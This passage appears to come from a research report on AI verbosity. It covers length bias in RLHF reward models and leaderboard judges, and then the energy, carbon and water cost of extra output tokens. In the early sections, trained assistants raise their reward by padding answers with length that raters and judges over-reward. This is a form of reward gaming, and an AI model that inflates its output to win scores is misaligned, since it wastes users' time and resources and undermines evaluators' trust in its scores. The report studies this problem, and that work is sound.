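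**P(A preferred to B) = e^*R*(A) ÷ (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))**

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise contests into ratings. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. In the last stage, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much during this stage.

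Training can reward long answers even though length is not an explicit goal at any stage. If raters choose the longer response slightly more often than not, the reward model can learn to score longer responses higher, and the assistant can then raise its score by generating more text.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked response length through these stages, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three public preference datasets. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and measured the improvement in reward within each bin.

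| Source of preferences | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers (Stack) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Machine-made pairs (RLCD) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

In WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length, and the assistant's answers more than doubled in length during training. Singhal and colleagues traced this to which patterns are easy for reward models to learn. On most pairs, the reward model gave each answer close to a 50% chance of being preferred. Where it was confident, it tended to favour the longer answer, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one. The 2% figure is unreliable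 because the assistant's answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a run with a stronger penalty on drift, the figure was 15%.

The team also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting assistants to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three sets. Training with the real reward models gave similar win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%, which suggests that those models taught little besides length. But longer responses did not always win. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although those responses were longer than the length-trained assistant's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on drift ruled out empty repetition, so the assistant had to become more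 descriptive to write more.

### Judges and leaderboards

Developers also choose between versions of a model by their leaderboard scores, which can also favor longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, examined a popular test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They tested the baseline model against its own ordinary responses, varying only the prompt. It won 64.3% of comparisons when asked for as much detail as possible, but 22.9% when asked to be concise while keeping all the necessary information.

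Their remedy was to predict each verdict from three terms and then remove one of them:

**chance of winning = logistic(strength of the model + effect of the length difference + difficulty of the instruction)**

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. Setting the length term to zero estimates how the model would have done had its responses been as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the verbose version won 51.6% and the concise one 41.9%. The test's ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous responses. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a real improvement is borderline (p = 0.07).

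People also favour length, though agreement with Chatbot Arena suggests that the automatic judge had favoured it more. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, added length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation to separate their effects from the strength of the model. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose, according to the site, which is now called Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls on a newer leaderboard, which also adjusts for loading time.

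*SciArena* (2025) compares the effect across sites. The length coefficient was 0.33 on Search Arena, where the models can search the web, 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, and 0.14 on SciArena, which uses questions about scientific literature. If these coefficients refer to one standard deviation of length difference, as is common in such regressions, a coefficient of 0.25 gives the longer of two otherwise equal responses a 56% chance of winning, about the same as in the WebGPT data.

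More recent studies mostly find the same preference, though its strength varies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature tested, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. That held among responses to the same prompt and after controlling for which model wrote them. But adding length and four other surface features raised the share of variation explained only from 22.6% to 25.6%. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses to clinical questions were systematically longer but no better on the measures that matter for safety. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), by contrast, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A gap that small suggests the raters had little preference for length, but a reward model might still learn a stronger one,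 given how much training amplified the preference in WebGPT.

### Newer reward models

Reward models have changed a good deal since 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent ones tend to favor shorter responses. But *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes reward models as often scoring long responses highly whether or not they are helpful, and lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as other possible sources of bias.

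Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually scored it above the wrong one when it was padded. Several newer models scored the correct answer above the wrong one less often once it was padded, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The researchers attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

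On open-ended prompts, the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt had an average size of 0.10 across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. The prompts and methods differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The crude form of the bias looks largely fixed, at least in openly released reward models. The developers of the leading commercial models don't release their reward models, and the YapBench scores show that chat models still produced plenty of padding through 2025.

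### Whether raters are wrong to prefer length

Longer answers may win because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Borisov and colleagues, concluded that this is the main reason. Voters also seem to care less about length when they want a single fact. In *Search Arena* (2025), the length coefficient was 0.156 for factual lookups, against 0.334 overall. This is what one would expect if voters preferred longer answers for their useful detail, but the coefficient for lookups was still positive, so some preference for length remained.

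Holding length fixed only partly separates the two explanations. Suppose a long answer about a tax rule wins because it mentions an exception that the short one leaves out. The correction used by Dubois and colleagues would credit some of that win to length and remove it, along with the effect of any waffle. Their concise version still lost to the ordinary one after the correction, and the scores don't show whether it left out useful content or the correction was incomplete. Arena's *sentiment control*, which discusses a similar adjustment for emotional tone, acknowledges that positive wording may go along with better answers. The padded maths answers avoid this difficulty because each is a longer version of the same correct answer, but they cover only problems with checkable solutions.

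In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted points for every token. The responses got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training shifted from one feature the reward model scored highly to another. A simpler possibility is that phrases like "I'm not sure, but" take up tokens, so a penalty on length is partly a penalty on admitting doubt. Under either explanation, some of the text that looks like padding was useful.

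Raters' preference for length is therefore partly reasonable. It becomes a problem when training turns this modest preference into a general habit, which then appears in answers about penicillin and the number 42. Singhal and colleagues produced that habit with a freely available model and public data, and they were not selling tokens. A developer that gave its model away could get the same result by trying to please its raters. Padding can therefore arise without per-token pricing, though such pricing might weaken a company's wish to correct it.

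## How much energy an extra token uses

Overthinking adds tokens at the end of a reasoning trace, where each token can use several times as much energy as one at the start. Halving the number of tokens can therefore save more than half of the energy, but it may save much less on a lightly loaded server.

Energy here is in joules (J). A watt (W) is one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

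### Prefill, decode and memory

To handle a request, a model first processes the whole input in parallel (prefill), then generates the output one token at a time (decode). It usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep the model's weights (its parameters) in memory. During prefill, a GPU applies each weight it reads to many tokens, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. During decode, the GPU has to read the weights again for every new token and does little arithmetic with each weight.

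The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, occupy 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. A GPU that reads 3,200 GB a second needs 5 milliseconds to read them for each token, so it can't generate more than 200 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. Much of the chip is idle while the data arrives, but it still draws power.

When an output is long enough to contain much waste, decode usually takes most of the energy. *Towards Green AI* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) measured the energy use of ten small models on programming tasks. When the models wrote single functions, prefill took at most 3.4% of the energy. When they read 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and could write up to 300, prefill took between 5% and 23%. Prefill took most of the energy, 65% to 84%, only when the models could write no more than ten tokens.

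The KV cache increases the amount of data the server has to read. In each layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, two lists of numbers that it uses to draw on earlier text when processing later tokens. The server stores these lists to avoid recomputing them, but a standard model has to read all of them to generate each new token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache grows by about 0.13 MB per token (two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number), so it occupies 1.3 GB after 10,000 tokens.

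For a single user, that is a small addition to 16 GB of weights. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 increases the data read for each new token by only about 7%. Solovyeva and Castor measured a similarly gentle rise in energy per token. In outputs of up to 2,000 tokens, the last token took about 20% more energy than the first in two models, and 5% to 11% more in three others. A long prompt also raises the energy per token, because it fills the cache before decode begins. With longer inputs, the energy for each of CodeLlama-7B's early output tokens rose from about 5.2 J to 7.7 J, while Phi4-4B's hardly changed.

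### Sharing the weights between requests

Providers usually process requests from many users together. In a batch of 64 requests, the GPU reads the 16 GB of weights once to generate 64 tokens, or 0.25 GB per token. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for each token, which limits the batch size if a provider has promised quick responses.

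In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) reran seven model configurations with one request at a time, after first running them on a busy server with eight GPUs. Output per second fell by a factor of 11, while power fell by a factor of only 1.5. On average, each token took 6.6 times as much energy.

Every request in a batch uses the same weights, but each has its own KV cache. Long outputs therefore leave room for fewer requests. Suppose the GPU in the example has 80 GB of memory. After the weights, 64 GB remains for caches, which is enough for 488 requests of 1,000 tokens each or 49 requests of 10,000 tokens. With either length, one step of decode reads all 80 GB. It yields 488 tokens when the requests are short and 49 when they are long, so the reading per token rises tenfold, compared with 7% for the single user. (The calculation leaves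 out arithmetic and the memory a server needs for other purposes, so real increases should be smaller.)

Chung and colleagues saw this with Qwen 3 32B. In ordinary conversation with thinking off, its responses averaged 627 tokens, the GPU could serve 512 requests at once, and each token took 0.151 J. On graduate-level science questions with thinking on, responses averaged 7,035 tokens, the GPU could serve only 128 requests at once, and each token took 0.312 J. The science responses averaged 11 times as many tokens and took 23 times as much energy, 2,192 J per response instead of 95 J.

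At the same batch size of 128, the science questions still took 1.5 times as much energy per token as the other work because their sequences were longer. The smaller batch accounts for the rest of the doubling. Because the task changed along with the thinking mode, the factor of 23 doesn't measure how much energy thinking adds to the same question.

Adding hardware can save energy if it makes room for larger batches. A single Nvidia H100 GPU running GPT-OSS 120B, one of OpenAI's open models, could serve only 64 requests at once because the model's weights filled most of the GPU's memory. Two H100s could serve 2,048, and at their most efficient setting they used 68% less energy per token.

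### Adding up a request

The energy of a request is the sum of its parts:

**energy of a request = prefill energy + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*N**

Here *N* is the number of output tokens and *e*ₜ is the energy used to generate the token at position *t*. Because the cache keeps growing, *e*ₜ rises with *t*.

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for this sum by counting the arithmetic and memory operations in each phase. They then fitted four constants to measurements of 13 models on an H100. In their formula, each output token takes a fixed amount of energy plus an amount proportional to the text before it:

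***e*t = *a* + *b* × (input tokens + *t*)**

In the researchers' formula for Llama 3.1 8B, prefill takes 0.018 J per input token. Each output token takes a fixed 0.025 J (*a*) plus 0.000034 J (*b*) for every token before it, so the total includes a term that grows with the square of the output's length. The researchers applied the formula to a reasoning model with the same dimensions, using AIME problems that averaged 105 input tokens. They calculated 312 J for an output of 3,515 tokens and 1,125 J for one of 7,330, so about twice the tokens take 3.6 times the energy.

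The constant *b* depends on the model's design. Many newer models share keys and values between attention heads, which shrinks the cache. For a model of this size with 512 tokens of input and 512 of output, the formula gives about 0.15 J per token with no sharing and 0.06 J when groups of seven heads share.

These figures are less certain for long traces. The formula's average error was 12% on the data used to fit it, but those outputs were no longer than 4,096 tokens. Under the formula, the 7,330th token takes about ten times as much energy as the first, a steeper rise than Yang and Armour measured in much longer outputs.

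Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also divide accuracy by energy to get "intelligence per joule". For the reasoning model above, this ratio is highest at 3,515 tokens, where the model solves 15% of the problems, compared with 44% at 8,145 tokens. A user who stopped at 3,515 tokens would lose about two-thirds of the right answers, so the ratio is a poor guide to which tokens are unnecessary. Yang and Armour similarly avoid such ratios because they can favour models that use little energy but are not very capable.

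When energy per token rises over a trace, later tokens take a larger share of the energy than their number suggests. Suppose it rises steadily from 1 unit to 3, for an average of 2. The last third of the tokens then averages 2.67 units and takes 44% of the decode energy, while the last half takes 62.5%. Chen and colleagues found that about half of the tokens on solved problems came after the first correct answer. If energy rose this steeply, a count of those tokens would understate their share of the decode energy by about 12.5 percentage points.

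### What thinking mode adds on busy hardware

Yang and Armour measured how steep the rise is in practice, as part of a much larger test of 86 open-weight checkpoints (released versions of models) with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks covered instruction following, general knowledge, science, two levels of maths, programming and the use of software tools. The hardware ranged from a consumer graphics card to the eight-GPU server. The researchers kept each system full with a queue of requests, metered the GPUs directly, and left out the start and end of each run, when the hardware was not fully busy. Their main figures exclude the energy used by cooling and, on most systems, by everything in the server except the GPUs.

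Forty-four pairs of runs used the same weights on the same hardware, with thinking mode on in one run and off in the other. Thinking multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in eight pairs, all from Qwen models, whose median change was −0.7 points. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points. Gains were smaller where the score without thinking was already high, which supports the idea that reasoning helps most where a model has room to improve.

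The scores may have fallen because answers were cut off, rather than because the extra reasoning led to wrong ones. The researchers capped outputs at between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and marked an answer wrong if the cap cut it off. Turning thinking on raised the share of requests that hit the cap from 3% to 17%. In the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, the share was between 25% and 62%. If their unfinished answers had been right as often as their finished ones, those four would have scored between 78 and 88. That estimate is probably too high, because models tend to run out of tokens on harder problems. It also leaves out the energy needed to finish the answers.

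Yang and Armour reran four configurations with caps of up to 128,000 tokens. Raising the cap beyond 32,000 increased scores by 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 and 6 to 21 points on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, and used between 1.1 and 6.1 times the energy. In the last doubling of the cap, one model used 1 Wh for each additional AIME point and another used 239 Wh. Some of the long traces were therefore worth generating, but a buyer would have to know the model to tell which.

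In the same four reruns, energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 or so tokens of output and the last. The reason is visible in the server logs. The KV caches stayed close to filling the memory, but the number of requests running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting level, while power stayed at 78% to 94% of its starting level. A server that draws 90% of its original power while generating tokens at 30% of the original rate uses three times as much energy per token.

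Late tokens might instead have seemed to use more energy because the benchmark was running out of questions, leaving the last few traces to run almost alone. Memory was nearly full, so that is unlikely to be the main reason. But four configurations are a small sample, and the increase built up over very long outputs. A trace of 5,000 tokens ends before the second stretch of 8,000 begins, so these measurements give little evidence of how much its energy per token rises.

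A meter on a commercial server might not show that later tokens take more energy than early ones. The server processes long traces and short replies together, reading the model's weights once for all of them at each step. Dividing its power equally among the tokens it generates makes late and early tokens appear to take the same energy. But a long trace's cache still occupies memory that could have served several short requests.

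Yang and Armour also found that token counts are an unreliable way to compare the energy use of different models. In 18% to 24% of pairs of configurations, the one that generated fewer tokens used more energy. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens with thinking off, yet their energy use differed by a factor of 23. Of the 25 configurations that no other beat on both score and energy, only 10 remained unbeaten when the comparison used tokens instead of energy. OckBench is therefore a better guide to verbosity than to energy use. When the model and system stay the same, generating more tokens does use more energy.

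The same tokens also use different amounts of energy depending on how a provider runs the model. Storing the weights with 8 bits per number instead of 16 cut GPU energy by 27% and left scores almost unchanged. Energy varied about fourfold across four hardware platforms, though the ranking of models by energy barely changed.

### One request at a time

A study of newer hardware seems to contradict the evidence on late tokens. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. They gave it 90 AIME problems and MATH-500, with thinking mode on and off:

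| Test | Thinking | Output tokens per problem | Energy per token | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME | Off | 5,991 | 29.75 J | 178.2 kJ |
| AIME | On | 10,506 | 29.80 J | 313.2 kJ |
| MATH-500 | Off | 1,488 | 29.68 J | 44.2 kJ |
| MATH-500 | On | 1,800 | 29.76 J | 53.6 kJ |

Thinking mode raised the energy per AIME problem by 76% because the model generated 75% more tokens. The energy per token hardly changed, even between MATH-500 outputs of 1,800 tokens and AIME outputs nearly six times as long. Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy, so the results don't show how much of the extra output was unnecessary.

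Luo and colleagues' results differ from Yang and Armour's mainly because of batching. Luo and colleagues ran the maths problems one at a time, as in the earlier single-user example, so a longer trace couldn't crowd out other requests. For each new token, the GPUs read all the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model, about 54 GB, and the growing cache added little to that. The two studies are compatible, but Yang and Armour's conditions are closer to those of a busy commercial service.

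Running one request at a time also explains why each token took about 30 J, roughly 100 times the figure for Qwen 3 32B in Chung and colleagues' tests. The two GPUs together drew about 840 W and generated about 48 tokens a second, or 17.5 J per token. Luo and colleagues also counted the rest of the server, including processors and fans, which brought the total to nearly 30 J per token. In their tests, GPU meters did not capture 41% to 45% of the server's energy use.

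The same server used far less energy per token when it handled ordinary chat requests in batches. With 16 requests arriving each second, it generated 1,494 tokens a second at 1,375 W, or 0.92 J per token. At that rate, the 10,506 tokens of an average AIME trace would take about 10 kJ instead of 313 kJ. Long traces wouldn't batch as well as chat, so they would take more than 10 kJ, but most of the 313 kJ still comes from how the researchers ran the test.

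The same caution applies to the AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced as a standard way to compare models' energy use. In December 2025 the project released results for 40 open models, each of which answered 1,000 prompts. According to Fortune (2025), reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models with no reasoning mode or with it switched off. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), a nearly identical article from the day before, gives the figure as 100 times, so Fortune's lower figure is probably a correction.

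The project measures energy while the GPU handles one request at a time (a batch size of 1). Chung and colleagues object that this leaves the GPU underused and so inflates the results. The objection is sound for the energy of a single answer, but weaker for the ratio between reasoning and ordinary answers, because the energy of both is inflated. This method may even understate the ratio, because it doesn't capture how lengthy reasoning traces reduce the number of requests a GPU can handle at once.

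A more likely reason for the gap between 30 and Yang and Armour's 3.7 is the choice of questions and models. If a model answers a simple question in 30 tokens with thinking off and 900 with it on, it generates 30 times as many tokens. On a hard maths problem, it may write out its working either way, as Qwen3.8-27B did when it averaged 5,991 tokens on AIME with thinking off. The AI Energy Score average also includes comparisons between different models, while Yang and Armour used the same weights with thinking on and off. Their 3.7 is the better estimate of the effect of turning thinking on for hard problems. For simple questions, both the multiple and the share of extra tokens that are unnecessary could easily be much higher.

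### What removing a token saves

So far, "energy per token" has mostly meant an average, the total energy divided by the number of output tokens. Removing one token saves its marginal energy, which is the difference between the total energy with and without it, and this can be very different from the average.

The average energy per output token differs from the energy an extra token uses, partly because the average includes prefill, which a shorter output doesn't reduce. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues apply their formula to a request to Llama 3.1 8B with 5,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. The average is 0.56 J per output token, but one more token would add only 0.20 J. In a long trace, the last token uses more than the average. For the 8,145-token AIME output, the average is 0.17 J and the last token takes 0.31 J.

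A larger difference arises because servers draw a lot of power even when they are partly idle. Luo and colleagues' tests with chat requests make it possible to estimate the effect:

| Requests per second | Server power | Tokens per second | Average energy per token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 4 | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| 16 | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

Power rose by 190 W and output by 1,093 tokens a second from the lightest load to the heaviest. Each additional token therefore took about 0.17 J, including the prefill for the extra requests. That is 19% of the average energy per token at the heaviest load and 6% at the lightest. If a user asked this server for a shorter answer, each token avoided would immediately save only a small part of that average.

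The saving is larger if a shorter answer lets the GPUs go idle. In another test by Luo and colleagues, with the model working as a programming agent, the two GPUs drew about 800 W while generating text and about 150 W while waiting for other software. When the server handles one maths problem at a time, finishing one token sooner means the GPUs spend 1/48 of a second at 150 W instead of 840 W. That saves about 14 J, nearly half of the 30 J average, if the rest of the server draws the same power.

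*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) cites evidence that GPUs reserved for a model can stay in a high-power state even with little visible activity. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), which studies programming agents, subtracts the GPU's idle power from its total before attributing the rest to tokens. The result is closer to the energy a shorter output saves immediately, but it understates the full energy needed to provide the service.

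On a full server with a queue, removing tokens may not reduce power, because the next request takes the freed place, but the server gets through more work. Over months, a lasting fall in output could let a provider switch servers off or install fewer of them. The saving would then include the power those servers would have drawn while partly idle. Per token removed, it would approach the average energy per token, or exceed it if the removed tokens came from the ends of long traces.

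The right figure therefore depends on the decision. The marginal figure, which is often small, is right for a person deciding whether to ask for one shorter reply. The average is more accurate for a developer deciding how much a widely used model should write, provided that the number of servers eventually adjusts to the amount of work.

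## From one query to total electricity, carbon and water

Companies that disclose energy use usually give a figure per query, meaning one prompt and the response to it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query in a blog post that Willison (2025) quotes. A 10-watt bulb uses about 0.33 Wh in two minutes.

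### What the three figures include

| Source | Figure | Statistic | Basis | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Median prompt, May 2025 | Meters on Google's servers | AI chips, the rest of the server, idle spare machines, cooling and power conversion |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Median simulated query | Published server speeds and power ratings | A busy server, cooling and power conversion |
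| Altman | 0.34 Wh | "Average" query, June 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |

Google's figure also includes the smaller models that classify and route prompts. It leaves out the user's device, the internet connection and the training of the model. Google puts the same median prompt at 0.10 Wh when it counts only active AI chips, so the choice of what to include changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

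Oviedo and colleagues had no meters on a commercial service. They calculated the energy from a formula:

**energy per query = overhead × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second**

Suppose a server draws 7,140 W and generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users. A 300-token response then takes 931 J. Multiplying by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion gives about 1,120 J, or 0.31 Wh. The researchers repeated this kind of calculation 10,000 times with randomly chosen output lengths, power levels and overheads. Their baseline combines three open models with more than 200 billion parameters each, and assumes 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens.

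The three figures are close enough to suggest that older estimates of about 3 Wh are too high for ordinary chat, but their agreement shows little else. Altman didn't say whether his average was a mean or a median. Google didn't publish the length of its typical response, and Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that it didn't precisely define a prompt either. Without these details, nobody can convert Google's or OpenAI's figure into energy per token.

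### Long requests and the median

A median is the middle value, so it stays the same however much energy the largest requests use. Suppose nine requests use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth request, with long reasoning, uses 4 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, but the mean is 0.67 Wh and the long request uses 60% of the total energy. If it used 40 Wh instead, the median would still be 0.3 Wh.

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much this matters. The researchers drew requests at random from six types of work, each with its own spread of input and output lengths. Commercial developers keep their designs secret, so they used four stand-ins based on large open models and assumed servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. They estimated how long each request would take from the chips' arithmetic and memory speeds, multiplied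 that time by the server's power, and added allowances for cooling, networking and spare capacity. They tuned the simulation on six of Nvidia's published tests and checked its speeds against 13 others, 12 of which it matched to within a factor of two.

| Type of request | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| Long document | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
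| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |
| All requests | 0.30 Wh | 0.80 Wh |

The overall mean is 2.7 times the median. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity, and the top 1% used 23%. Total electricity use is the number of requests multiplied by the mean, not the median.

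Garland and Heneghan then applied the simulation to an Australian university with 20,000 students. They estimated that its students and staff send about 17 million messages a year, which use 17.3 MWh of electricity. Multiplying the number of messages by the median energy per message gives only 5.1 MWh, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. In their high-use scenario for 2030, the same method gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 15.

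Most of the 2030 shortfall comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Each message in that scenario leads to an average of 2.2 model calls, and many include long documents or the results of earlier steps. Even multiplying all the calls by the overall mean would account for only 39% of the electricity. Processing the extra input to agents uses 43% of the total. Shorter answers would reduce that input only where one step's wordy output becomes the next step's input.

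The size of these errors depends heavily on assumptions. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of requests themselves, and their range for the university in 2030 is 42 to 831 MWh. They find it reassuring that all three company figures fall near the middle of their distribution. That supports their estimate of the median, but not their assumptions about the rare, very large requests that raise the mean. Even so, a modest number of long reasoning requests is enough to make a median misleading.

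### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues (2025 preprint, published in *Joule* in 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler mix of requests. They compared ordinary queries with long ones, which had a median of 5,000 output tokens and which they describe as 15 times longer. The median energy rose 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh.

The real increase is probably larger. The speed tests behind the estimate stopped at 4,000 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues assumed that a server stays equally fast beyond that point. Servers usually slow down as outputs grow, so the researchers acknowledge that their figure is likely too low for very long outputs.

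They estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would take 0.73 GWh, although a billion times the median is only 0.31 GWh. Much of the gap comes from the spread of output lengths. The researchers used an exponential distribution, in which most outputs are short and a few are very long. Its mean is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430. Differences between the models and servers widen the gap further. The total also includes a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand during the day, networking and spare machines, which the per-query figure leaves out. Dividing the total by that factor gives a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query, or 1.8 times the median:

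**1 billion × 0.31 Wh × 1.8 × 1.31 = 0.73 GWh**

If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 GWh. The 100 million long queries use about 1.04 GWh of that, or 61%, and the 900 million ordinary ones use about 0.66 GWh. A company could move a tenth of its traffic to long reasoning and more than double its electricity use, while the median energy per query it publishes would rise only slightly.

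### Carbon and water

Two formulas convert electricity into carbon dioxide and water:

**carbon dioxide = electricity × carbon intensity of the grid**

**water = electricity × (water for cooling per kWh + water for generation per kWh)**

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases, emitted in generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Garland and Heneghan list 0.041 kg for France, 0.384 kg for the United States and 0.671 kg for India. Water use depends partly on how the data centre cools its machines, since some centres evaporate water and others circulate it in a closed loop. Many power stations also evaporate water.

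*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the carbon intensity of a data centre in Texas as 0.332 kg per kWh. The centre's closed-loop cooling evaporates no water, but generating its electricity uses 1.29 litres per kWh. Oviedo and colleagues' median long query takes 3.91 Wh, so there it would emit 1.3 g of carbon dioxide and use 5 mL of water, about a teaspoon. An ordinary query of 0.31 Wh would emit 0.1 g and use 0.4 mL. The long query would emit about 0.16 g in France and 2.6 g in India.

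Google's published figures are lower, at 0.03 g of carbon dioxide and 0.26 mL of water for the median prompt. Google uses market-based accounting, which credits the clean electricity it buys against its emissions. At the average carbon intensity of the American grid, generating 0.24 Wh would emit about 0.09 g. Garland and Heneghan object that buying renewable energy certificates doesn't necessarily reduce emissions from the grid. Google's water figure covers cooling but not power generation. At the Texan rate, generation would add 0.31 mL and more than double the total.

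According to Elsworth and colleagues, the French developer Mistral reports much higher figures than Google, at 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 mL of water for a 400-token response. Mistral's figures come from a life-cycle assessment, which normally counts effects from raw materials to disposal, so comparing them with Google's is a poor way to judge which company's model is more efficient.

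Average carbon intensity is also only a rough guide to what a shorter answer would save. A small fall in demand affects whichever power station reduces its output in response, and that station may be dirtier or cleaner than the average. The answer also varies with the data centre that handles the query and the time of day, as Science News notes in *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*

### Fourteen models on one chip

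Dauner and Socher (2025), in *Energy costs of communicating with AI*, estimated emissions for 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions on philosophy, history, law, algebra and school mathematics, and then the same questions without the options. The researchers measured the energy used on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than those in the studies above, and converted it to emissions at 480 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, a global average. Using a different grid's carbon intensity would change every estimate by the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect how the models compare.

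Over all 1,000 questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model emitted 28 g and got 33% right. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 emitted 2,042 g and got 79% right. The most accurate model was Cogito 70B with reasoning on, which emitted 1,341 g and got 85% right.

The largest difference was on the multiple-choice questions, where Cogito 70B emitted 412 g with reasoning and 8.2 g without it. Part of this fifty-fold difference arose because Dauner and Socher limited ordinary models to a one-word answer but set no limit for reasoning models. When every model could write freely, reasoning raised emissions about four- to six-fold, closer to the 3.7-fold rise in energy that Yang and Armour measured.

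Reasoning raised Cogito 70B's accuracy on the free-response questions from 76.4% to 78.8%, or 12 more correct answers out of 500. Some of the extra emissions therefore came from reasoning that improved the answers, and some probably came from text that changed nothing, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. In one clear case of waste, a small DeepSeek-R1 model generated 14,187 tokens on a single mathematics question, although the prompt asked only for the number of the right option.

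The absolute emissions don't transfer well to a commercial service. At 480 g per kWh, the large DeepSeek-R1 model's free responses took about 5.5 Wh each, more than Oviedo and colleagues' median for much longer outputs from larger models. An older chip and a lightly loaded server could explain most of the difference, though Dauner and Socher don't say how many requests they ran at once.

### Training on long outputs

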